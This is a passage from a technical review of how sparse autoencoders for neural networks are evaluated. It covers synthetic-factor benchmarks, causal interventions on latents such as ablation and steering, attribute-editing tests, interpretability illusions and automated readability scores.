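| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, modified training | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, modified training | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, modified training | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
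| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | at most 1 |

In this space, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest factor. An average of 0.54 could therefore mean that 46% of the factors have a perfect match and the rest have a match no better than chance.

The modified versions of the three standard designs revive dead latents or keep them from dying, lower the learning rate at the end of training, and use a different L0. Much of the original failure therefore came from how researchers trained the SAEs. But each modified result comes from a single run, and the recipes come from a search over SAEs trained on this same benchmark. Researchers can't tune an SAE for a language model by checking it against the true factors, because they don't know what those factors are.

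Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, changes both how an SAE infers which factors are present and how it learns their directions. It infers which latents are active without an encoder, by starting from a guess and revising it repeatedly. This makes latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same evidence.

BeFOND illustrates the benefit with a lawn that either rain or a sprinkler could have made wet. Each has a 10% chance of being active. Rain adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn and 3 to that of the roof, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only, and the readings are noisy. If the lawn reads 2 and the roof 1.5, the probability that the sprinkler is on is 29%. If the roof reads 3 instead, rain explains the wet lawn, and that probability falls to 3%. For these two cases, the best encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the inputs returns 14% and 6%,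 and BeFOND's method returns 23% and 2%.

Vafaii and colleagues proved that this limitation is general. If a factor's direction overlaps with another's and isn't parallel to it, no encoder of this kind can compute the exact probability that the factor is present. This extends O'Neill and Klindt's result about exact strengths to whether a factor is present at all. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK, in which a latent's activity depends on all the others. That difference might partly explain why TopK did so much better than the other designs in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, but nobody has tested that explanation.

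The second change helps BeFOND learn rare factors by rescaling its updates to compensate for how often each latent is active. In ordinary gradient descent, a latent's direction improves only on inputs where the latent is active. So if the activities are held fixed, a factor that appears on one input in 2,000 takes at least 800 times as long to learn as one that appears on 40% of inputs. For Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, a simplified analysis gives a lower bound of about 28 times as long.

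BeFOND's average F1 over all factors was 0.97. These results are strong evidence that SAE-like methods can recover the factors when the activations really are sparse sums. They are also evidence against the idea that a more powerful way of finding the active latents necessarily leads to worse features. However, BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### From artificial data to language models

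Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the benchmark is harder than a language model in at least one way. Trillions of random directions in the space of a large modern model would overlap less than the benchmark's directions do. An SAE could therefore fail the benchmark because of interference that is weaker in a real model.

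How hard the problem is for a real model depends on how many factors it has and how many are active at a time, and nobody knows either number. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. If the model has a million factors and 50 are active at a time, the rough rule requires about 500 dimensions, far fewer than the vectors have. If 200 are active, as the decoder-based estimate of L0 suggested, it requires about 1,700. The first case resembles SynthSAEBench, and the second is closer to the test of Korznikov and colleagues.

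SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench, and a higher L0 makes latents more sensitive but less specific. This agreement depends on the size of the dictionary, however. With 16,384 latents, matching pursuit recovers the factors much better than the standard designs do with their original training. The smaller dictionary may be the better model of real SAEs, which probably have too few latents. But reproducing a few known patterns does not show that the benchmark's underlying structure is right.

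Vafaii and colleagues checked this more directly by also training their methods on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. BeFOND, the method that won on artificial data, beat BatchTopK here too. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.83 against 0.75 on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others. Its best single latents were also slightly more accurate as classifiers.

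The rest of the ranking was different on Gemma. Another iterative method, which Vafaii and colleagues call mean-field, had an average similarity of 0.78 on the artificial data, compared with 0.54 for BatchTopK with its original training, but it scored below BatchTopK on both Gemma tests. Either mean-field depends on some property of the artificial data that Gemma lacks, or it needed different training, or the Gemma tests don't measure recovery well.

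Artificial data can also help test the scores that researchers use on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether such scores agree with how well each SAE recovered the true factors. One score measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. When the test removed many latents, SAEs with better recovery tended to get worse scores. The method can't check readability scores, because factors made of random numbers have no meaning to describe, or RAVEL, because there is no language model to edit.

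### Matching latents that never fire

In all these tests, researchers chose the directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) instead uses a small network that learned its own directions during training, and tests whether latents with the right directions also behave correctly. The network is trained to compress 32 inputs into 8 numbers and then rebuild them. Each input is zero 95% of the time, and errors on later inputs count for less. The network learned to store 22 of the inputs and ignore the other 10.

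Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the 8 numbers and matched each of the 22 stored factors to the latent with the closest decoder direction. Bal then switched on one factor at a time, in 500 examples, and checked whether its latent fired. On average only about one of the 22 factors is active, so an SAE with 4 active latents has more than it needs. A deliberately degraded SAE had 13 active latents.

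In the degraded SAE, 17 of all 22 factors, or 77%, had a latent that never fired for them. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that it holds for up to 77% of the factors that passed a standard test of direction recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. SAEs with this setting recovered only about 11% of the factors on average, or two or three of the 22, so most of the 17 must have failed the test of direction too. Of the 17, Bal names only one that passed, with a similarity of 0.92.

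A repeat with more tightly controlled training gives a clearer comparison:

| | 4 active latents | 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Factors with a matching direction | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches that never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Typical effect of removing the latent on its own factor, relative to others | 134 times | 68 times |

The degraded SAE's count changed from a few matches to 18, which shows that a rate from a single run is weak evidence. Results for the better SAE were mostly good. For 20 of the 22 factors, it had a latent that pointed in the right direction and fired, and removing a latent typically had little effect on anything but its own factor.

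The two exceptions had almost perfect similarities, 0.9997 and 0.9998. They occurred because the small network had stored some pairs of factors as opposite directions. Bal ignored the sign of the similarity, so a latent that pointed along factor 1 also counted as a match for factor 8, which points the opposite way. The latent fired for factor 1, but its value can't be negative, so it couldn't fire for factor 8.

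These two matches therefore result partly from the scoring, since a test that kept the sign would have rejected both. The SAE must have used other latents to rebuild factor 8, because adding factor 1's direction would increase the error. Bal kept only the closest direction for each factor, so the audit could have missed a correctly oriented latent with a slightly lower similarity. SynthSAEBench's score for directions also ignores the sign.

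The same latents could still steer the network. When Bal gave factor 1's latent a negative value, which it never has in normal use, factor 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Someone could use this latent to turn factor 8 up but not to detect it. Being able to steer a factor with a latent is therefore not evidence that the latent fires when the factor is present.

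Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative examples each. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven matching latents never fired on its concept. This shows that the failure can occur in a real model, but the matches were too few and the estimates of the concepts' directions too rough to show how common it is.

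### Models with partly known variables

Board games are a compromise between artificial data and ordinary language. A model trained on lists of moves has to learn its own internal variables, but a program can replay the moves and label every position exactly. In 2024, Karvonen and others compared SAE latents from chess and Othello models with labels for parts of the board, such as whether a given square holds a knight, and for simple strategic patterns.

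Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that tests of this kind may rely on concepts that make sense to people but aren't the ones the model uses. For example, an Othello model might record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. A latent that captured this variable perfectly would agree with the label "black" on only about half the moves, so a test based on colour would count it as a failure. The board labels are exact, but they describe known causes in the world, which are true factors in the first sense and only candidates for true factors in the third.

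Makelov and colleagues therefore chose a task for which earlier work had traced much of the model's computation. GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that the model detects which name is repeated and where it appears, then uses this information to avoid copying that name. The relevant variables are the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first.

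Makelov and colleagues used the labels for these variables to build a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation vector over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They approximate the activation vector for any sentence as the overall average plus three such directions, one for each variable. One can change Mary to a different name inside the model by subtracting Mary's direction and adding the new name's.

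This dictionary gave them a standard for judging SAEs, with three tests:

1. Does the model still do the task when the reconstruction replaces the activation vectors, and does it fail when they remove the reconstructed part?
2. Can they change one variable by editing a few latents, whatever those latents seem to mean?
3. Do latents whose descriptions mention a variable also have the matching effect on the model?

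SAEs trained on sentences from the task and SAEs trained on general web text both had interpretable latents for the task. Some of the SAEs trained on the task could be used to edit the variables about as well as the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs did well, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

They also saw two problems, and reproduced both in small artificial examples. SAEs tended to split what looks like one concept into many latents, and to favour factors with larger magnitudes. They favour larger factors because leaving out a factor that is twice as strong adds four times as much squared error. A variable could therefore be important to the model's answer but missing from the dictionary because its contribution to the activation vector is small.

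This is better evidence about language models than any result on artificial vectors, because the variables come from a real model and later layers use them. But it covers one narrow task in a small model, and the best editing results came from SAEs trained only on sentences of that type. The editing test was also designed not to distinguish between an SAE that found the same variables as the supervised dictionary and one that found a different, equally effective set. An SAE can pass if several latents together encode a name, even if none of them corresponds to that name alone.

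## What interventions on latents show

A latent's effect on the model's output can serve as independent evidence for its description, because standard SAE training does not use the output. The text on which the latent fires cannot replace this evidence, because it generally does not determine the latent's effect, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. For example, suppose every activation vector in a sample has the value 3 along some direction. Adding 5 × (value − 3) to the model's output score would not change the score on any prompt in the sample, but raising the value by 1 would now raise the score by 5 more than before. No correlation or probe fitted to those prompts could reveal the difference. This problem is common in small samples. Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most 11 similar prompts, and almost all of a typical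 steering edit lay outside the directions in which a group's vectors varied.

The evidence is weaker if researchers search thousands of latents for one with the desired effect. In that case, they need to confirm the effect on new prompts.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

As before, x is the activation vector, and latent j has value f_j and decoder direction d_j.

- Ablation replaces x with x − f_j d_j, and the later layers run as usual on the new vector. It has no effect where the latent is inactive.
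- Steering replaces x with x + c d_j, where the researcher chooses c. It can add the direction even where the latent was inactive.
- Attribution estimates these effects without changing anything. It uses the gradient g, which gives the rate at which an output score changes with each entry of x. The estimate is −f_j(d_j·g) for ablation and c(d_j·g) for steering.

If a latent has the value 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit along its direction, attribution predicts that ablation will lower the score by 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives this prediction for every latent, while ablation needs a separate run for each. But the prediction relies on the score changing linearly with the latent's value. If later layers respond to the direction only up to a value of 1, the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution predicts no effect even though ablation would change the score.

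Attribution works well for single latents. Guo and colleagues tested it on four pairs of models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the latent's activity. The probe scored below 50% probably in part because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier tokens.

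In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ablated two latents that a method based on activity had ranked first and 23rd. Ablating the first-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. They chose this example after their main analysis, so it only illustrates the problem.

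Ablating a latent can fail to reveal its role, because other latents may carry the same factor or the model may recover the information from another token. For these reasons, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chatbots adopt, uses steering, which adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

Steering is an easier test to pass than ablation. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few latents can change the model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many. Ablation removes the concept completely only if researchers have found all the latents that carry it. Successful ablation is therefore stronger evidence than successful steering that a small group of latents contains the whole concept, but failed ablation doesn't show that the ablated latents are irrelevant.

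### Latents that detect and latents that act

A latent may respond to one thing and promote another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first listed the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's output. They then calculated two scores:

- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.
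- The output score measures how probable the top-ranked token from the list becomes when they raise the latent by ten times the largest latent value on a neutral prompt.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers mostly had high output scores, and few latents had high scores on both.

One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This latent may well pass the identity of the current word to later layers, but a test for more uses of "primary" would not detect this. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced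 fluent text about hair.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. The generated texts contained an average of 0.5–0.6 tokens from the latent's list without selection, and 1.1–1.4 when only latents that scored above 0.9 were used. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the selection and the measure of success use the same list.

A separate benchmark, AxBench, is a better check because it grades whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. With the strictest selection, the average grade rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (1.2 times). The paper's headline gain of two to three times is relative to the lower SAE grades published with AxBench. The new averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the selection, so they don't show that SAEs can steer towards any given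 concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents whose activity best tracks a behaviour are often not the best for steering it.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* looks for both roles in the weights, without using any text. It compares a latent's encoder with the model's input token vectors, and its decoder with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. It counts a latent as semantic if the latent's ten best-matching tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

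About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed the output-side test. These shares depend on the paper's cutoffs, each set at the median for one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses different vectors for input and output tokens, latents matched input tokens in early layers and output tokens in late layers. This agrees with the pattern Arad and colleagues found.

The paper then ablated semantic latents and compared each with a non-semantic latent that had a decoder vector of similar length and fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Ablating it typically changed the score of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latent.

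Latents that fail the semantic test may serve other functions. The paper also compares decoder directions with the next layer's attention heads. These heads determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. The weights suggested that some latents control which tokens a head attends to. Ablating one of these typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as ablating a matched latent. For latents that seemed to make a token attract attention, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large as for a matched latent.

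These results show that weights can predict what a latent does, including effects that wouldn't appear in any description of the text that activates it. But each ablation used the prompt on which the latent fires most strongly, so the results don't show how much the model relies on the latent in ordinary text. In the last layers, a latent's effect on output tokens is also close to simple arithmetic, because little computation remains between the latent and the output.

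A latent can be readable but have no detectable effect. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a physics model that estimates the direction of incoming neutrinos. Removing some of its readable latents changed the angular error by at most 0.05 degrees, with similar results in four separately trained SAEs. Removing a latent related to brightness changed the error by 12 to 15 degrees.

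### Changing one fact without changing another

In RAVEL, the attribute-editing benchmark, an edit might have to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on text about Paris and on text about Tokyo, and encode the activation vectors for the two names with the SAE.
2. Learn from training examples which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
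3. Decode the edited latents, put the result back into the model, and let it complete sentences about Paris.
4. Average two scores: how often the target attribute changes as intended (Cause) and how often the others stay the same (Isolation).

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with 0% for Cause and 100% for Isolation. In the original benchmark, *RAVEL* (2024), an SAE did only slightly better on facts about cities, scoring 52.8% overall, with 23.7% for Cause and 81.9% for Isolation.

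Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four SAEs on 40 cities and compared them with individual neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns which directions to copy. The table gives their layer 1 results for edits meant to change a city's country but not its continent. The last column gives the share of facts that the model still got right when the unedited reconstruction replaced its activation vectors.

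| Method | Country correct | Continent correct | Average | Facts kept without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95% | 51% | 73% | 95% |
| Bloom SAE (standard) | 49% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the output | 84% | 24% | 54% | 67% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve the output and later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% | 1% |

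The DAS result shows that the model stores the two facts in directions that a linear method can separate. The best SAE only matched the neurons, and neither result is good evidence that the method separated the facts. The neuron method copied 89% of the neurons, and it may have got the continent right in 46% of cases mainly because many pairs of cities are on the same continent. The last SAE's 1% is hard to reconcile with its 86% after editing, so that measurement may be unreliable.

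Later SAEs, including the BatchTopK and BeFOND SAEs tested by Vafaii and colleagues, did much better on Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best of the designs they compared, and that scores tended to rise with L0, even when L0 was above 400. These scores are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 results because the models and test facts differ.

Even a high score shows only that some group of latents separates the attributes, because the method can copy any number of latents. It doesn't show that a single latent stands for "country". Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with frozen random components can score about as well as fully trained ones.

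### When the right effect has the wrong cause

Steering along a latent's direction adds some of every factor that the direction overlaps. If the direction is an equal blend of two perpendicular true directions, 10 units of steering add about 7 units of each, so the other factor's effect appears along with the labelled one. If the direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the true one, the same steering adds 3 units of the true factor, which may be as strong as the factor ever gets in ordinary text. A researcher who looks only for the labelled effect would count both cases as successes.

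Strong steering can also push activation vectors outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that some experiments multiply latents' values by up to 15. Smaller edits can have the same effect. For example, if the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though both original vectors are natural. Grant and colleagues also found that unedited SAE reconstructions differ measurably from natural activation vectors. Such differences are harmless if later layers don't respond to them, but they can trigger computations that the model never performs on real text.

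The effect of a latent may depend on how much it is changed. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that fires where the model's answer includes a disclaimer that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Raising the latent by 500 instead made the answers sound like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. For scale, activation vectors at that layer had an average length of about 1,577. In the neutrino model, moving the brightness latent either above or below its natural value made the prediction worse, so the latent doesn't act as a simple control for brightness.

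Comparing an edit to latents with edits along random directions can show whether its effect is just general damage to the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents together, which sometimes made the model fill recipes and repair instructions with placeholder text. Suppressing any one of them at the same setting left these texts intact. They then steered along random directions, distorting the activation vectors by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 texts with the three latents suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the effect depended on the directions and not just on the size of the edit. But the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third, so researchers should compare a latent's effect with that of random directions rather than with zero.

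### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also work through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output using three hidden neurons:

- The hidden values are (x, 0, x).
- The output is 2 × the second value + the third value.

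The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input on to the output. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we copy the component along one direction from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5).

1. Copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.
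2. Copying the first or second neuron alone leaves the output at 1.
3. Copying the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The direction in step 3 looks exactly as good as the true one. The difference between the inputs comes from the first neuron, and the effect on the output comes from the second, which never varies when the model runs normally.

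Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used DAS to find a direction among the hidden neurons of one layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Copying it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they first removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying all the neurons in the layer did not reduce the preference at all. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same test, with reductions of 140.7% and 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

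In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to both the evidence and the word "illusion". They pointed out that the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model share this signal, so a large shift in preference matters even if the answer stays the same.

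Wu and colleagues also showed that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the three-neuron network, the part of the third neuron's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shortened direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect. But if we rescale the direction to length 1, copying along it gives the full output of 5. The same is true for the illusory direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the neurons. So neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial here, since a different choice of axes would swap the directions' roles.

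In GPT-2, the whole-layer result is more convincing than the disputed test. If editing one direction has a large effect but copying the whole layer has none, the edit has probably separated effects that normally cancel each other out.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. No benchmark prompt activated these pathways, so the models' normal behaviour stayed the same. They switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing pronouns, 81–100% of DAS's successes worked mainly through planted pathways of the most easily detected kinds. Checking whether the edited vector looked natural did not help, because on this task edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural vectors than other successful edits were.

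Such pathways may be rare in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test that prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. But the check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

None of these experiments on hidden pathways edited SAE latents. SAEs should be less prone to the problem than DAS, because standard SAE training doesn't search for directions that change the output. Searching a large dictionary for latents with the desired effect, or learning which latents to select, as in RAVEL, brings back some of the risk.

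### What the reconstruction leaves out

The results also depend on how researchers handle the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Guo and colleagues keep it and subtract only the latent's contribution. This leaves the rest of the activation vector intact, but part of the factor may remain in the error. Suppose a factor has strength 1 and the SAE captures only 0.8 of it. Ablating the latent then leaves 0.2. If later layers respond fully to anything above 0.1, the output doesn't change, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the factor doesn't matter.

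Arad and colleagues instead run the model on the edited reconstruction, without the error. Dropping the error can change the output by itself, as the last column of the GPT-2 table shows, so the right baseline is the unedited reconstruction, not the original model. The choice doesn't always matter much. In Karvonen and colleagues' RAVEL tests, adding the error back lowered the score by only about 0.02.

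### What a convincing causal test would include

A strong case that the model uses a latent's factor would combine five kinds of evidence:

- Necessity: ablating the latent on ordinary text where it fires removes the predicted effect. If other latents carry the same factor, researchers ablate them together.
- Sufficiency: where the factor is absent, giving the latent a value from text where the factor is present changes the output in the predicted way.
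- Selectivity: other outputs hardly change. Bal divides the change in the target output by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio near 1 is no better than general damage.
- Natural range: the effect appears at values that the latent has on real text, and later layers also stay within their normal range. Researchers test several strengths, since one may be misleading.
- Random-direction control: the effect is much larger than that of many random directions that distort the activation vector equally. Other latents that fire at the same position make an even stricter comparison.

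Researchers should also run these tests both with and without the reconstruction error.

The giraffe latent from the animal-drawing example could pass all five tests. Prompting the network for a unicorn's attributes would show that the latent doesn't match a true factor, but researchers would think to try this only if they already suspected that the network's variables are attributes rather than animals.

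## Readability scores and random controls

A causal test requires running the model many times for each latent, and a large dictionary has millions of latents. Researchers therefore judge most latents by the text that activates them, which they either read themselves or give to a language model.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any automated measure. One of them rated latents and neurons from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rater formed a hypothesis about each one, then gave up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well it fitted the activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the effects on the next token and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, so for a typical neuron the rater could not form any hypothesis. But rating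 by hand is slow, and the sample included only 162 latents and neurons.

An automated interpretability score, or readability score, replaces the rater with language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short texts with the activating tokens highlighted and describe what they had in common. A second model, the judge, then used only this description to predict where the latent fires in other texts. Describing a million latents this way costs about $200. The judge's task can take several forms:

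- Simulation: the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- Detection: the judge decides whether a whole text activates the latent.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the latent really fires on those tokens.

Detection and fuzzing can give the same latent different scores. Suppose a latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose, but its description mentions only the word "the". The correct highlights will match the description, so the fuzzing score will be high. The detection score will be low, because the judge will predict that the latent fires on almost any English text.

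In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored fuzzing by the chance that the judge rates a correctly highlighted text above an incorrectly highlighted one. For example, suppose the judge rates three correctly highlighted texts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three incorrectly highlighted ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The correct text gets the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

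Readability tests have different baselines. Karvonen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on 14 texts per latent, ten of which they drew at random. A rare latent will normally be inactive on all ten, so a judge who always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts, so the same judge would score 0.50. A readability of 0.8 is therefore much more impressive on Korznikov and colleagues' test.

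### Scores that need no description

Some monosemanticity scores don't use a description of the latent. One approach compares a latent's activity with human labels for concepts, which requires labelled data. Another uses a separate network to measure how similar the activating inputs are, so the score depends on the network. The average similarity between two images is 0.52 when measured with the image model CLIP, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3. Latents therefore look more monosemantic when CLIP is used.

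Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, avoid both problems by using the SAE's other latents. They treat a latent as active on an input if its value is above its average in training. If A and B are the sets of latents active on two inputs, the similarity of the inputs is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of latents active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of inputs that activate it.

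Suppose latent 1 fires on three images. The active latents are 1, 2 and 3 on the first image, 1, 2 and 4 on the second, and 1, 5 and 6 on the third. The first two images share two of the four latents active on either image, so their similarity is 0.5. Each of the other two pairs shares one of five, so its similarity is 0.2. The score of latent 1 is the average of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which is 0.3.

The new score is based on the idea that a latent for bird wings will often fire together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent will fire with a more varied set. On SAEs for DINOv3, the new score had a correlation above 0.75 with the similarity-based score in 16 of 18 settings. The images that activated high-scoring latents also tended to be visibly coherent, while a latent with a score of 0.05 fired on animals, textures, boats and food.

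But the score measures how uniform a latent's contexts are, and a single concept can occur in very different contexts. A perfect latent for "red" would fire on cars, apples and sunsets, so it would score poorly. A latent that blended two factors would score well if they usually occurred together. Splitting a latent can also raise the score. In the example, a narrower latent that fired only on the first two images would score 0.5. The score may therefore be higher for the narrow latents that large dictionaries produce, whether or not the model uses such narrow categories.

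### How readable latents can mislead

Researchers often look only at the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic this way, so their rater also saw examples from weaker levels of activation. Paulo and colleagues found that automated descriptions based on the strongest examples were short and specific but missed much of the latent's other activity. Descriptions based on examples sampled evenly across all levels of activation covered more of that activity but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

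A readability score depends on the description as well as the latent, so a clear latent can score poorly if its description is vague. In an example Heap and colleagues give from Pythia-6.9B, the texts that activate one latent most strongly all contain "Proctor" or "Procter", usually in the company name Procter & Gamble. The description mentioned just short fragments of words, and the score was only 0.71.

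A wrong description can also score high. Another latent fires on "Kre" in names such as Kreber and Kreiger, but its description, words starting with "Re", still scored 0.96. In a version of the model with random weights, a latent for the ending "unted", as in "haunted", scored 0.93 with a description about the token "ol". The judge may have recognized which highlights were deliberate without relying on the description. A high fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence even that the description is right.

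These tests rarely reveal when a latent fails to activate on text containing its concept. If one text in a thousand contains the concept, ten random texts have about a 1% chance of including an example. A latent that missed half of all examples would therefore almost never get a lower score as a result. This helps explain how some of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested could be highly readable but insensitive.

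A low score can be misleading too. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore proposed a score based on interventions, which measures how much more easily a judge can guess the description after reading text the model generated with the latent changed.

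The data can make even an arbitrary direction look meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied this in BERT, an early language model from Google, before researchers used SAEs on language models. They took the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or lay furthest along a random direction. Two annotators then looked for a common pattern, without knowing whether they were looking at such a set or at ten sentences drawn at random:

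| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns often changed with the dataset. For neuron 221, the top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those in novels were about people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

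Bolukbasi and colleagues explained this partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction are likely to have something in common. Each dataset also covers a different region of the space, so the common theme changes from one dataset to another. A pattern that holds in only one dataset may therefore reflect the data more than the direction. Researchers who read an SAE latent's top examples can likewise mistake a pattern in the data for the latent's meaning, even though SAE latents are not random directions.

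### SAEs trained on random networks

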